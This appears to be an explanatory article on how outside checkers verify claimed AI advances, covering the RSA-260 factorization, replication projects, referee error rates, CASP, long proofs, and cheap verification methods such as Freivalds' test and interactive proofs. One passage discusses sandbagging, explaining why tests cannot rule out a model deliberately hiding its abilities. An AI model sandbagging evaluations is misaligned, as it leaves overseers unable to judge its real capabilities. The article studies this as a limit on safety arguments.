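# How far outside checkers can verify the claimed advances of a capable AI system

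## What does it mean to verify an AI system's claimed advance?

Verifying an advance in artificial intelligence (AI) means establishing whether something that a laboratory or researcher has announced is real. Such announcements include proofs of mathematical theorems, flaws in common software, experimental findings, scores on standard tests, and figures for how fast a laboratory's own research is speeding up. Anyone with a computer can confirm some of these, but confirming others requires records that only the laboratory holds. Collas (2026), a mathematician writing about AI's effect on the field, lists "who can check the claims of AI companies" among its pressing questions.

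The claimant is the person, laboratory or AI system that announces the advance. An outside checker is a person or body that tests the claim, had no part in producing it and does not answer to the claimant. A laboratory's own testing team is therefore not an outside checker. Sometimes the claimant supplies a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer far easier to confirm than it was to find. For example, a route drawn through a maze is a certificate that the maze has a way out.

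Most announcements combine three claims that need different evidence. The output claim is that a particular result (a proof, program, measurement or finding) is correct. The provenance claim is about which system produced the result, how much human help it had, how many attempts it took and what it cost. The capability claim is that the system can now do a whole class of tasks it could not do before, or that it is improving at a stated rate.

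### A worked example: the factors of RSA-260

RSA, an encryption scheme from 1977, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. In 1991 the company its inventors founded published a list of such products and offered prizes for factoring them. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online with the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 has 260 digits, and according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* it was the largest number on the list that anyone had factored.

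The output claim is easy to settle. The blog post *New RSA number factored* prints RSA-260 and both factors in full, so readers can check the factorization without trusting Lu or Cognition. They can start by hand. The factors end in 581 and 379, which multiply to 220,199, and RSA-260 also ends in 199. Three matching digits prove little, but a computer can multiply the full factors in a fraction of a second and compare every digit.

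Finding the factors is far harder. RSA-250, the previous number in the series, took about 2,700 core-years to factor (one core-year is one processor core running for a year), spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). A member of the team that factored it told Scientific American to expect RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation.

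Multiplying the factors together does not show how they were found, and accounts of that conflicted. Lu credited "good old paper and pencil", perhaps as a joke. Scientific American reported that the feat seemingly involved no AI, while noting conflicting reports from Devin, Cognition's own AI system. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak-language report by kjfriedo on the Czech technology site Root.cz, credited graphics processors (GPUs) and AI agents in its headline. Scientific American was correct about the factors, but its guess that Lu had sampled primes at random and tried dividing by each cannot be right, because there are roughly 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits and no computer could try a noticeable fraction of them.

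The factors of one number are weak evidence of the capability to factor the next. Sixteen days after Lu's post, a researcher at a different company, Anthropic, was credited with factoring RSA-896, a new record 34 binary digits longer than RSA-260, using the company's AI model Claude and idle GPUs (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). No one could have predicted that from Lu's 130 digits. The two records also don't bring ordinary encryption keys within range. The minimum recommended key today has 2,048 binary digits, and *New RSA number factored* estimates that breaking one would take about 10¹⁰ times the effort of RSA-260.

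Quantum computing offers clearer cases of correct factors that don't reflect a real advance. Shor's algorithm, the standard method for factoring a number N on a quantum computer, picks a base a and looks for its period, the smallest positive r for which aʳ leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. For N = 15 and a = 11, the period is 2, because 11² = 121 leaves remainder 1. The numbers on either side of 11 then give the factors, since 10 shares the factor 5 with 15, and 12 shares the factor 3.

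Smolin, Smith and Vargo (2013) showed in *Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer* that for any product of two different odd primes there is a base with period 2. With that base, the quantum part of the calculation becomes so small that a coin toss can replace it. They tossed a penny 20 times and "factored" RSA-768, a number with 768 binary digits. They had to know the answer beforehand, because their method for finding the base starts from the two primes. They were criticizing a series of real experiments that had relied on the same shortcut to varying degrees.

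A claimant can also choose a number that is easy to factor. In 2024, researchers reported factoring 2,048-digit binary numbers with a D-Wave quantum device. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) pointed out in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer* that the two primes behind each number were only 2 or 6 apart. If the primes are x − d and x + d, their product is N = x² − d², so N + d² is a perfect square. Here d can only be 1 or 3, so one square root is enough to find the primes. Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote a program for the VIC-20, a home computer from 1981, and ran it on an emulator. It factored all ten published numbers, each of which would have taken about 16.5 seconds on the original machine. The primes in real keys are never so close together, so neither demonstration is evidence that anyone can break a real key.

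RSA-260 is better evidence than either of these, because someone else chose the number in 1991 and kept the factors secret. Unless the factors leaked, Lu could not have started from the answer or picked an easy case.

### Lower and upper bounds on capability

A correct output sets a lower bound on the ability of the whole combination of people, software and hardware that produced it. The bound applies to an AI system alone only if the provenance claim is true. In the RSA-260 case, it applies to Lu and an unknown set of tools.

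A single success also doesn't show how often the system succeeds. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* gives a rare full tally for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and improves them by trial and selection. Four mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution in 23, equalled it in 36 and fell short in eight. Because the count includes failures, readers can estimate a success rate. One of the four, Terence Tao, warned Quanta Magazine that AI's successes in mathematics are more often scattered "among a big sea of unreported failures".

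No collection of outputs can show that a system is unable to do more, so outputs cannot establish an upper bound on its abilities. The ordinary reason is that testers may not have drawn out everything the system can do. Elicitation is evaluators' term for the prompts, tools, supporting software and extra training that bring out an ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's own evaluation gives only a lower bound, because an outsider with a better set-up or more computing power may get more out of the same model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation made much more difference on certain tasks than changing the model version.

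A system may also hold back, which researchers call sandbagging. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical account of why tests cannot rule this out, based on the distinctions each party can draw. Suppose an examiner who cannot tell red from green shows coloured cards and asks for a match to each. A candidate with full colour vision can pass for someone with the examiner's eyesight by treating red and green as one colour. But a candidate who confuses blue with yellow, which the examiner can tell apart, must treat both cards alike and will get one of them wrong. A pass therefore shows that the candidate sees at least as finely as the examiner, but not how much more finely. Harder questioning does not change this, and only an examiner with sharper eyesight can establish a higher minimum.

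Mahran's theorems are about telling inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task. Mahran also assumes that the stronger system can work out how its examiner perceives things. The theorems are not evidence that any existing system conceals its abilities. They matter in practice for safety arguments, because a developer who argues from test behaviour alone that a model lacks a dangerous skill must assume that the model cooperated. A claimed advance is inherently easier to check than a claimed lack of skill, because it requires only a lower bound on the model's ability.

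### Three ways a checker can fall behind

A claim that people could check in principle may still go unchecked, for example because claims arrive faster than anyone can read them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt. By mid-November nobody had run the recommended tests on many of them, according to a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Monperrus calls this mismatch "bandwidth asymmetry" and says that an AI system can draft fifty research papers in the few hours a careful reader needs to evaluate one. Monperrus expects the queue to grow and tired reviewers to cut corners until they approve work without really checking it.

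Even a single claim can cause a separate problem, delay. Alessandro Masullo wrote, without using AI, a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months when a colleague, Ravi Vakil, posted it publicly in November 2026. Torres recounts that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. So AI can shorten a delay as well as add to the volume of claims, at least when the argument has a fault, because an expert can examine a specific alleged gap fairly quickly. If the models had found nothing, the long reading would still have been necessary.

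The remaining difficulty is that an argument may pass every test although nobody can follow it. Proof assistants have made this possible. In these programs, such as Lean, people or AI systems write every step of a proof as code, and a small component called the kernel checks whether each step is valid. Levent Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers confirmed within a day that it proves the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, but people expect distilling its ideas to take years. In the archive of the Lean users' Zulip chat, one contributor argues that human authors convey insight through small choices, such as notation and the order of the argument, and that a machine-made proof can be entirely correct without any of this. A checker who cannot follow the argument has to rely on the software and on the formal statement,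 which is the theorem written in the proof assistant's language. People still have to check that this statement matches the theorem they had in mind.

Hiring more reviewers would relieve the first problem and perhaps the second. It would do little for the third.

### Who the outside checkers are

Journals rely on referees, specialists who read a paper before publication. Volunteer communities, such as the users of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, do similar work in public. Software maintainers, the people responsible for a program's code, try to reproduce a reported flaw before they fix it. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test AI models directly, and so do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Rival laboratories have the expertise and computing power to repeat expensive work, but they also have a commercial interest in what they find.

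These checkers differ most in how much they depend on the claimant's cooperation. As Collas notes, anyone competent can examine a published proof, whether or not the company approves. But an evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model, or count the failed attempts behind a success, can see only what the company agrees to show.

The table lists the main kinds of claim and the usual check for each. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them.

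| Kind of claim | Usual check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof assistant checks every step, and people compare the formal statement with the intended theorem | Why the theorem is true; how much of the work people did |
| Written proof | Specialists read the argument | Errors that the readers missed |
| Experiment | Another group repeats it | Whether the result holds in other conditions; how many failed trials came before |
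| Software or security finding | Maintainers run the program or reproduce the flaw | Faults that the tests did not reach; how many false reports came with the true one |
| Benchmark score | An evaluator reruns the test | Whether the model saw the answers in training; what better elicitation would bring out |
| Rate of progress | Outsiders compare successive models' scores over time | What the laboratory's unreleased models can do; how much of the gain came from AI |

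## How were scientific claims checked before AI, and how well did it work?

Most of the usual checks on AI claims are much older than AI. Historians have documented how some worked, and since the 1990s researchers have measured how well others work by planting errors in manuscripts and repeating many published studies. The measured success rates are lower than most people outside science would guess.

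### Witnesses and repetition

The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, took as its motto *Nullius in verba*, roughly "take nobody's word for it". Its fellows watched experiments at their meetings. Robert Boyle, who studied air with a vacuum pump, had witnesses sign a record of what they saw, and he described his experiments at great length so that distant readers could repeat them.

Repeating experiments was hard. Shapin and Schaffer (1985), in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*, found that only a handful of working pumps existed in the 1660s and that nobody built one from a written description alone. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens, who had his own pump, reported that water cleared of air bubbles stayed up in its tube after he pumped out the surrounding air. By Boyle's account it should have fallen, and Boyle suspected a leak. The London fellows did not see the effect until Huygens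 came over in 1663 and helped them produce it. The effect was real, and they had failed to produce it earlier because they lacked practice with the apparatus.

Many people can also confirm something that does not exist. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation that he named N-rays. He detected it by eye, in a dark room, as a slight brightening of a spark or a faintly glowing screen. The historian Mary Jo Nye counted at least 40 people who saw the effects and some 300 papers about them. But Lord Kelvin, William Crookes and several German physicists saw nothing, and neither did the American physicist Robert Wood, who went to Nancy in September 1904 to watch Blondlot at work.

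Blondlot believed that a prism spread the rays into a spectrum, and he measured the positions of its lines for Wood, who could not see them. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark and asked Blondlot to repeat the observation. Blondlot reported the same pattern as before, according to *September 1904*, an account from the American Physical Society. Wood described the visit in a letter to the journal Nature. In the years that followed, the French Academy received only one more report confirming N-rays, as the magazine Skeptic notes beside a reprint of the letter, although the debate continued and Blondlot never gave up.

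Wood tested N-rays by secretly removing a prism from the apparatus, and that one test was stronger evidence than the three hundred papers on them. The observers had all judged the effect by eye, which was unreliable, and they knew what they were supposed to see. Wood's test was the first that could distinguish a real effect from an imagined one.

### Cold fusion and the replication projects

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. They said the jar gave off more heat than chemistry could explain.

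Many laboratories tested the claim within weeks, because it promised cheap energy and the equipment was simple. Some of the first results seemed to confirm it. Researchers at Georgia Tech reported neutrons, then withdrew the report within days because their detector had been reacting to heat. In early May a team from Caltech told a meeting of physicists that it had found neither extra heat nor any product of fusion.

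Physicists could also test the claim by calculation, without a new experiment. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules on average, and about half of these reactions produce a neutron. One watt of heat from fusion would therefore require about 1.7 × 10¹² reactions and release nearly a trillion neutrons every second, enough to kill anyone who stayed near the jar. Fleischmann and Pons had reported roughly 40,000 neutrons a second, so the heat was either a measurement error or the product of a process unknown to physics. A US government panel concluded in November 1989 that the evidence was not persuasive. Thirty years later, a team funded by Google reported in Nature that it had spent several years trying to reproduce the effect and had found no evidence of it.

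Cold fusion was discredited quickly because so many people wanted to know whether it was real. Most published findings don't attract that much interest, so to learn how well ordinary results hold up, researchers have to choose a sample of them and try to repeat every one. They call this a replication project.

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), a group of about 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. The teams used the original materials where they could, consulted the original researchers, and recruited enough participants to have about a 92% chance of detecting each effect if it was as large as first reported. Of the original studies, 97 found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce. When those 97 were repeated, only 35 (36%) again showed a significant effect, and the effects were on average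 about half as large. Zimmer (2026), in The New York Times, puts the success rate at 39%, the share that the replication teams judged to have matched the original.

Laboratory biology has done no better. Zimmer reports that when another project repeated 50 cancer experiments on animals and human cells, fewer than half of the results held up. The team had planned to repeat 193 experiments but dropped most of them, partly because the papers left out necessary details and some authors did not supply them. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a network of more than 50 laboratories, repeated dozens of biomedical experiments and reported in 2025 that between 15% and 45% of the results held up, depending on the measure.

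The largest effort so far is SCORE, a programme that began in 2019 and involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Nature, 2026) reports its attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Other researchers reviewed each plan before work started, and the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The replications found the original pattern, with statistical significance, for 151 claims (55%).

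That percentage depends heavily on what counts as success. The researchers applied thirteen measures to the same data and got estimates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A failed replication also doesn't prove that the first finding was false. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, so published effects tend to be overestimates, and a second measurement of even a real effect will tend to come out smaller. The repeat may also have differed from the original in some way that mattered, as the London pumps did from Huygens's. Still, referees had approved nearly all the positive findings in these journals, and the odds that a careful repeat would agree with any given one were little better than even.

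### What referees catch

Referees usually work from the manuscript alone. They rarely repeat the experiment and may never see the raw data. Editors at the BMJ, a British medical journal, have tested how many faults referees notice by sending them papers with known mistakes.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn's *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998) took a paper that the journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on two of the eight weaknesses on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The experiment mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who the authors are, or when they must sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference.

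Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. They randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training, and sent each reviewer three papers. Every paper contained nine major and five minor errors. According to results quoted on the economist Chris Blattman's blog, reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training, then 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The courses had only small effects.

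A catch rate of 2.58 in nine is about 29%. If referees missed errors independently, at least one of two would notice a given error about half the time (1 − 0.71² ≈ 0.5), and at least one of three would notice it about 64% of the time. Real panels probably do worse, because some errors are harder to spot than others and referees tend to miss the same ones. The error reviewers reported most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

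These figures understate the value of refereeing, because a referee who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection without finding the other eight. But many referees missed the fatal flaw too. Fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection had noticed the biased assignment. All these papers described medical studies, so the exact rates may not apply to mathematics or computer science.

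### Blind prediction

Another approach is to have claimants commit to an answer before anyone has published the correct one. Biologists have done this since 1994 in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes have just been worked out, or soon will be, but are not yet public, and give contestants only the amino acid sequences. Contestants submit predicted shapes by a deadline, and independent assessors compare these with the laboratory results without knowing which team made which prediction.

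The main score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of amino acids that lie close to their true positions, averaged over four definitions of "close". The organisers informally regarded about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. In the hardest category, the best teams had scored around 40 for a decade. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, reached a median of 87 in that category and 92.4 overall.

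AlphaFold's result was good enough that the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. One of the assessors, Andrei Lupas, had an unusually strong test, a protein from a single-celled organism whose structure his laboratory had failed to determine in ten years. Nobody knew the structure, so it could not have been leaked. Lupas's team used AlphaFold's prediction to interpret its old X-ray data and determined the structure in half an hour.

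CASP supports a capability claim much better than a collection of published successes does, because the organisers rather than the contestants chose the proteins, there were dozens of them, and failures counted. A contestant could earn a trustworthy score even if nobody understood how its system worked. But this kind of test requires a supply of questions whose answers exist and have stayed secret, or will exist soon, and few fields have one.

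### Three long proofs

Mathematics has no experiment to repeat. Someone has to follow the argument, and a single faulty step can ruin it.

Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and no one had proved it in more than 350 years. Several mathematicians divided up the manuscript to check it. One of them, Nick Katz, spent the summer going through his part line by line and emailing Wiles whenever a step was unclear. Wiles could answer most of the questions quickly, but about two months in, one exposed a critical gap. He worked on it for a year, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor, and was close to giving up when he saw that an approach he had discarded would repair the proof. He published it in May 1995, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing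 Fermat's Last Theorem*.

Neither Wiles nor the lecture audience had noticed the gap. It was discovered because an expert insisted on understanding every step and Wiles was there to reply. Wiles also agreed that the objection was sound, so there was no dispute over whether a gap existed.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges (these fill about 74% of the space). The proof had some 250 pages of text and relied on 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data. A leading journal, the Annals of Mathematics, gave it to 12 referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not vouch for all of the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the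 problem". The journal still published the proof in 2005.

Hales wanted more than 99% certainty. He started a project to rewrite the whole argument for proof assistants, and he and his collaborators finished it in 2014, after about 20 work-years. So people could finish checking even this proof, but hardly any other theorem would justify that much work.

The third case, which concerns the abc conjecture, is still open after 14 years. The conjecture is about whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, called r, is usually larger than c. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is 30. The conjecture is that large exceptions are rare, meaning that for any exponent k greater than 1, c is larger than rᵏ in only finitely many cases.

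In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a claimed proof in four papers totaling more than 500 pages. It rested on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which almost nobody else knew. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with him in Kyoto and left convinced that the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper does not work. They argued that making Mochizuki's identifications consistent would introduce a factor so large that the final inequality could no longer prove anything. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. In 2021, his institute's journal published the papers. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision.

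A group of number theorists and Lean specialists has since tried to settle the matter. Their Project LANA, based at ZEN University in Japan, has worked at full scale since September 2024. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) describes workshops and retreats in four countries. In July 2026 the project published an interim report and suspended judgment. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) explains that many members found the same step unclear but could not say whether the cause was a real gap or their own lack of understanding.

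People disagree even about what that report shows. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, in a blog post, *Various and Sundry* (2026), takes it as confirmation that the journal published a proof with a gap and that refereeing failed. A reader replied with passages from the report in which the LANA team agrees that the argument Scholze and Stix examined would fail, but doesn't think it is the argument Mochizuki intended. The team reads his argument as depending on a different condition, which is "not manifestly false" but which they cannot prove. Woit answered, in what he calls a non-expert opinion, that an unproved condition at the crucial step is a gap whatever its exact form. That seems right as a description of the published proof, but it doesn't show that the gap is impossible to fill. Joshi takes another position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), which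 locates a weakness in an earlier theorem that Mochizuki relied on and offers a broader theory to make up for it.

Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, describes the deadlock as a vicious circle. Mathematicians won't make the effort to study the theory without some confidence that it is correct, and he thinks they cannot judge its logic without studying it in detail. He hopes a Lean version will break the circle. As of April 2026, his group was early in the first of five planned stages.

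On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the abc conjecture, along with solutions to many other well-known questions about numbers. He and a colleague had used Claude "heavily heavily", according to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026). A proof of the conjecture does not show that Mochizuki's proof is correct, because a true theorem can have a faulty proof. The disputed step in his proof still needs its own justification.

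### What fast machine output strains

Wiles and Hales got years of expert attention because they were established mathematicians working on famous problems. Most work gets far less. Mathematicians can't verify every result they build on, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out.

Without such a filter, the volume of claims can overwhelm experts. A large prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1908, drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. Edmund Landau, a professor at Göttingen, is said to have had cards printed with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, and students filled in the blanks. This worked because amateurs' errors were usually easy to find.

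AI has made errors harder to spot from the way a paper is written. Woit describes a physics paper that someone submitted in July 2026, less than 15 hours after the mathematical result it was based on appeared on social media. An AI system had written almost all of the paper. Woit judged it worthless, yet "not obviously distinguishable" from many other papers in the field. Fluent writing and correct notation are no longer even weak evidence that an author spent months on a problem.

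Useful work can arrive in the same quantities. OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog. Assigning two referees to each of the roughly 400 papers without any would require about 800 reports. If those referees did no better than the BMJ's, they would miss about half of the serious errors. Three of the papers without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error.

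The same difficulty is worse for replication, because repeating an experiment takes as long as it ever did. SCORE took years and hundreds of people to cover 164 papers.

AI also makes it harder to keep reviews independent. Reviewers who are short of time can ask an AI model for help, but if they all use the same model, or one trained in much the same way as the model that wrote the paper, several favourable reviews may be little better evidence than one. The N-ray observers in Nancy had a similar problem because they all relied on judging by eye.

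Blind tests are the checking method that best keeps up with fast systems, because a computer can score a thousand predicted protein shapes almost as easily as ten. But they need a supply of new questions. Every CASP target takes a laboratory months of work, and a system that can answer in minutes will quickly use up the available targets.

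## Why can checking an answer be cheaper than finding it, and when is it not?

A computer can multiply the factors of RSA-260 in a fraction of a second, but finding them by the usual method takes thousands of core-years. Complexity theory, the study of how much work computational problems require, explains what such problems have in common. It also describes claims that nobody knows how to check quickly, and a few for which no quick check can exist.

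### Short certificates

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every possible group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But once someone produces a list of 300 names, which serves as a certificate, a computer can check that they are all friends by looking up only 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 pairs.

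NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes-answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. For an input of length n, the certificate's length and the time needed to check it must both stay below some fixed power of n, such as n³, instead of growing like 2ⁿ. When the true answer is no, nothing offered as a certificate may pass the check. The class P, which lies within NP, contains the problems that a computer can solve from scratch within the same kind of time limit. Fortnow, in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026), informally describes P = NP as the idea that "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable".

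Fortnow is confident that P and NP differ but does not expect to live to see a proof. Without one, nobody can rule out a fast method for finding cliques or factoring large numbers. The gap between finding and checking in these cases depends on the methods people know, so it can shrink as those methods improve. The NP problem 3SAT, for example, asks for true-or-false values of n variables that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. Many theorists had assumed that the time to solve it must grow like cⁿ for some c greater than 1. In October 2026 an OpenAI model found a method that takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in blog posts archived with *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*. That is still far more than any power of n, whereas checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the list.

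### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant is calculated from the rates at which each output changes with each input. Near any point where the determinant is not zero, the map sends different inputs to different outputs. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must have a polynomial inverse, a second polynomial map that recovers the inputs from the outputs. If so, two different inputs could never give the same output.

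In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a map, found with the AI model Claude Fable, for which they do. Terence Tao wrote it out on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With inputs x, y and z, the three outputs are:

- F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To check the counterexample, a reader has to compute the determinant and confirm that three inputs give the same output. A computer algebra program can compute the determinant at once. Every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2. The reader can easily confirm by hand that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for example, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, F₂ = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 and F₃ = 2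 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Finding the map was much harder. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables, like F₁, has up to 120 coefficients to adjust. By Tao's reasoning, the determinant could have had 1,329 terms containing a variable, and all of them must vanish. (His post gives 1,299, which is an arithmetic slip.) Tao concluded that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to succeed.

Arno van den Essen (2026) later reached essentially the same map in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, using a few pages of ordinary algebra and choosing the simplest option at every step. But a search can look easy once the answer is known, and van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985 without finding a counterexample, took his starting point from Alpöge's. A former student pointed out to him that one of its three outputs, F₃, is a product of simpler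 polynomials. This alone guarantees that a map with a constant non-zero determinant has no polynomial inverse, so van den Essen looked for another output of the same kind and built the rest around it. He also remarked that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the map, apart from his use of AI, but the map can be checked just as well without knowing this.

In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated 20 July, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used the proof assistant Isabelle to confirm both calculations. They also extended the counterexample to every higher dimension by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged. The counterexample does not settle the conjecture in two dimensions. If the conjecture had been true in three dimensions, no example could have shown it, because a proof would have had to cover infinitely many maps.

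### Checking at random

A checker doesn't even need to do the algebra in the determinant. They can pick x, y and z at random from the whole numbers up to a million and check whether the determinant equals −2 there. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18, so if it isn't always −2, it can equal −2 at no more than 18 in every million of these points. Two independent trials would both miss the error less than once in a billion times.

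In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds used randomness in a similar way to check matrix products. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the ordinary method takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the product. That makes n³ multiplications in all, or a billion when n is 1,000.

Suppose a claimant says that C is the product of A and B, all n × n matrices. The checker makes a column r of n random digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and multiplies B by r, then A by the result. Separately, the checker multiplies C by r. The two final columns always match if C is the product, so a mismatch proves that C is wrong. Each test takes three multiplications of a matrix by a column, as *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) explains, so it needs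 about 3n² steps, or three million for n = 1,000.

A wrong product passes one test at most half the time. To see why, let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j. C can pass only if row i of D, multiplied by r, gives zero. Once every other digit of r is fixed, changing the jth digit from 0 to 1 changes that result by d, so at most one of the two values can give zero, and the checker picks each value with probability one half.

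The probability that a wrong product passes all twenty independent tests is therefore at most 1 in 1,048,576 (2²⁰). Together, the tests take about 60 million steps, roughly a seventeenth as many as ordinary multiplication.

The checker must choose r after the claimant hands over C, because someone who knew r beforehand could make a wrong table that passes. Fixed checks can also pass wrong tables when nobody is cheating. One older method for catching hardware faults compares the sums of rows and columns, and an infinite number of wrong tables pass it. Adding 1 to two opposite corners of a square of entries and subtracting 1 from the other two, for example, leaves every sum unchanged. Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory*, call it a longstanding challenge to remove the randomness while staying faster than full multiplication.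 They managed it for cases where only a limited number of entries can be wrong.

Matrix multiplication is also one of the few problems for which researchers have proved that finding an answer takes more computation than checking it. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that any method built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least n²·²⁵/2 multiplications or divisions, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n². For n = 1,000, however, the bound is only about 2.8 million, close to the amount of arithmetic in a single Freivalds test. The test saves much more at that size when compared with the multiplication methods people actually use.

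### Questioning a stronger prover

A list of 300 friends proves that a clique exists, but nobody knows a comparably short certificate that works whenever no clique exists. Checkers can do better if they can ask questions. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing power exchanges messages with a prover whose power may be unlimited. The prover must be able to convince the checker of any true claim. If the claim is false, the checker's random questions must expose it with high probability, whatever the prover replies.

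For example, suppose a dishonest prover claims that the values of g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy, over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1, add up to 10. The correct total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. The checker asks for a formula in x that gives the total over both values of y. The correct formula is 7x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 9, so the prover has to send a false formula whose values add up to 10, such as 8x + 1.

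The checker now picks a random x, say 5. The false formula gives 41, which commits the prover to the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 41 when it is really 36. The checker asks for a formula in y, and the prover has to lie again, perhaps giving 21y + 10 instead of 16y + 10. The checker picks y = 3. The prover's formula gives 73, but the checker can calculate g(5, 3) directly and gets 58.

A false claim passes a round only if the checker picks a number at which the true and false formulas agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the checker picks at random from a million numbers, a false claim has at most a two-in-a-million chance of passing both rounds. With 100 variables, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) values to add, but the checker would need only 100 rounds and would calculate the expression once.

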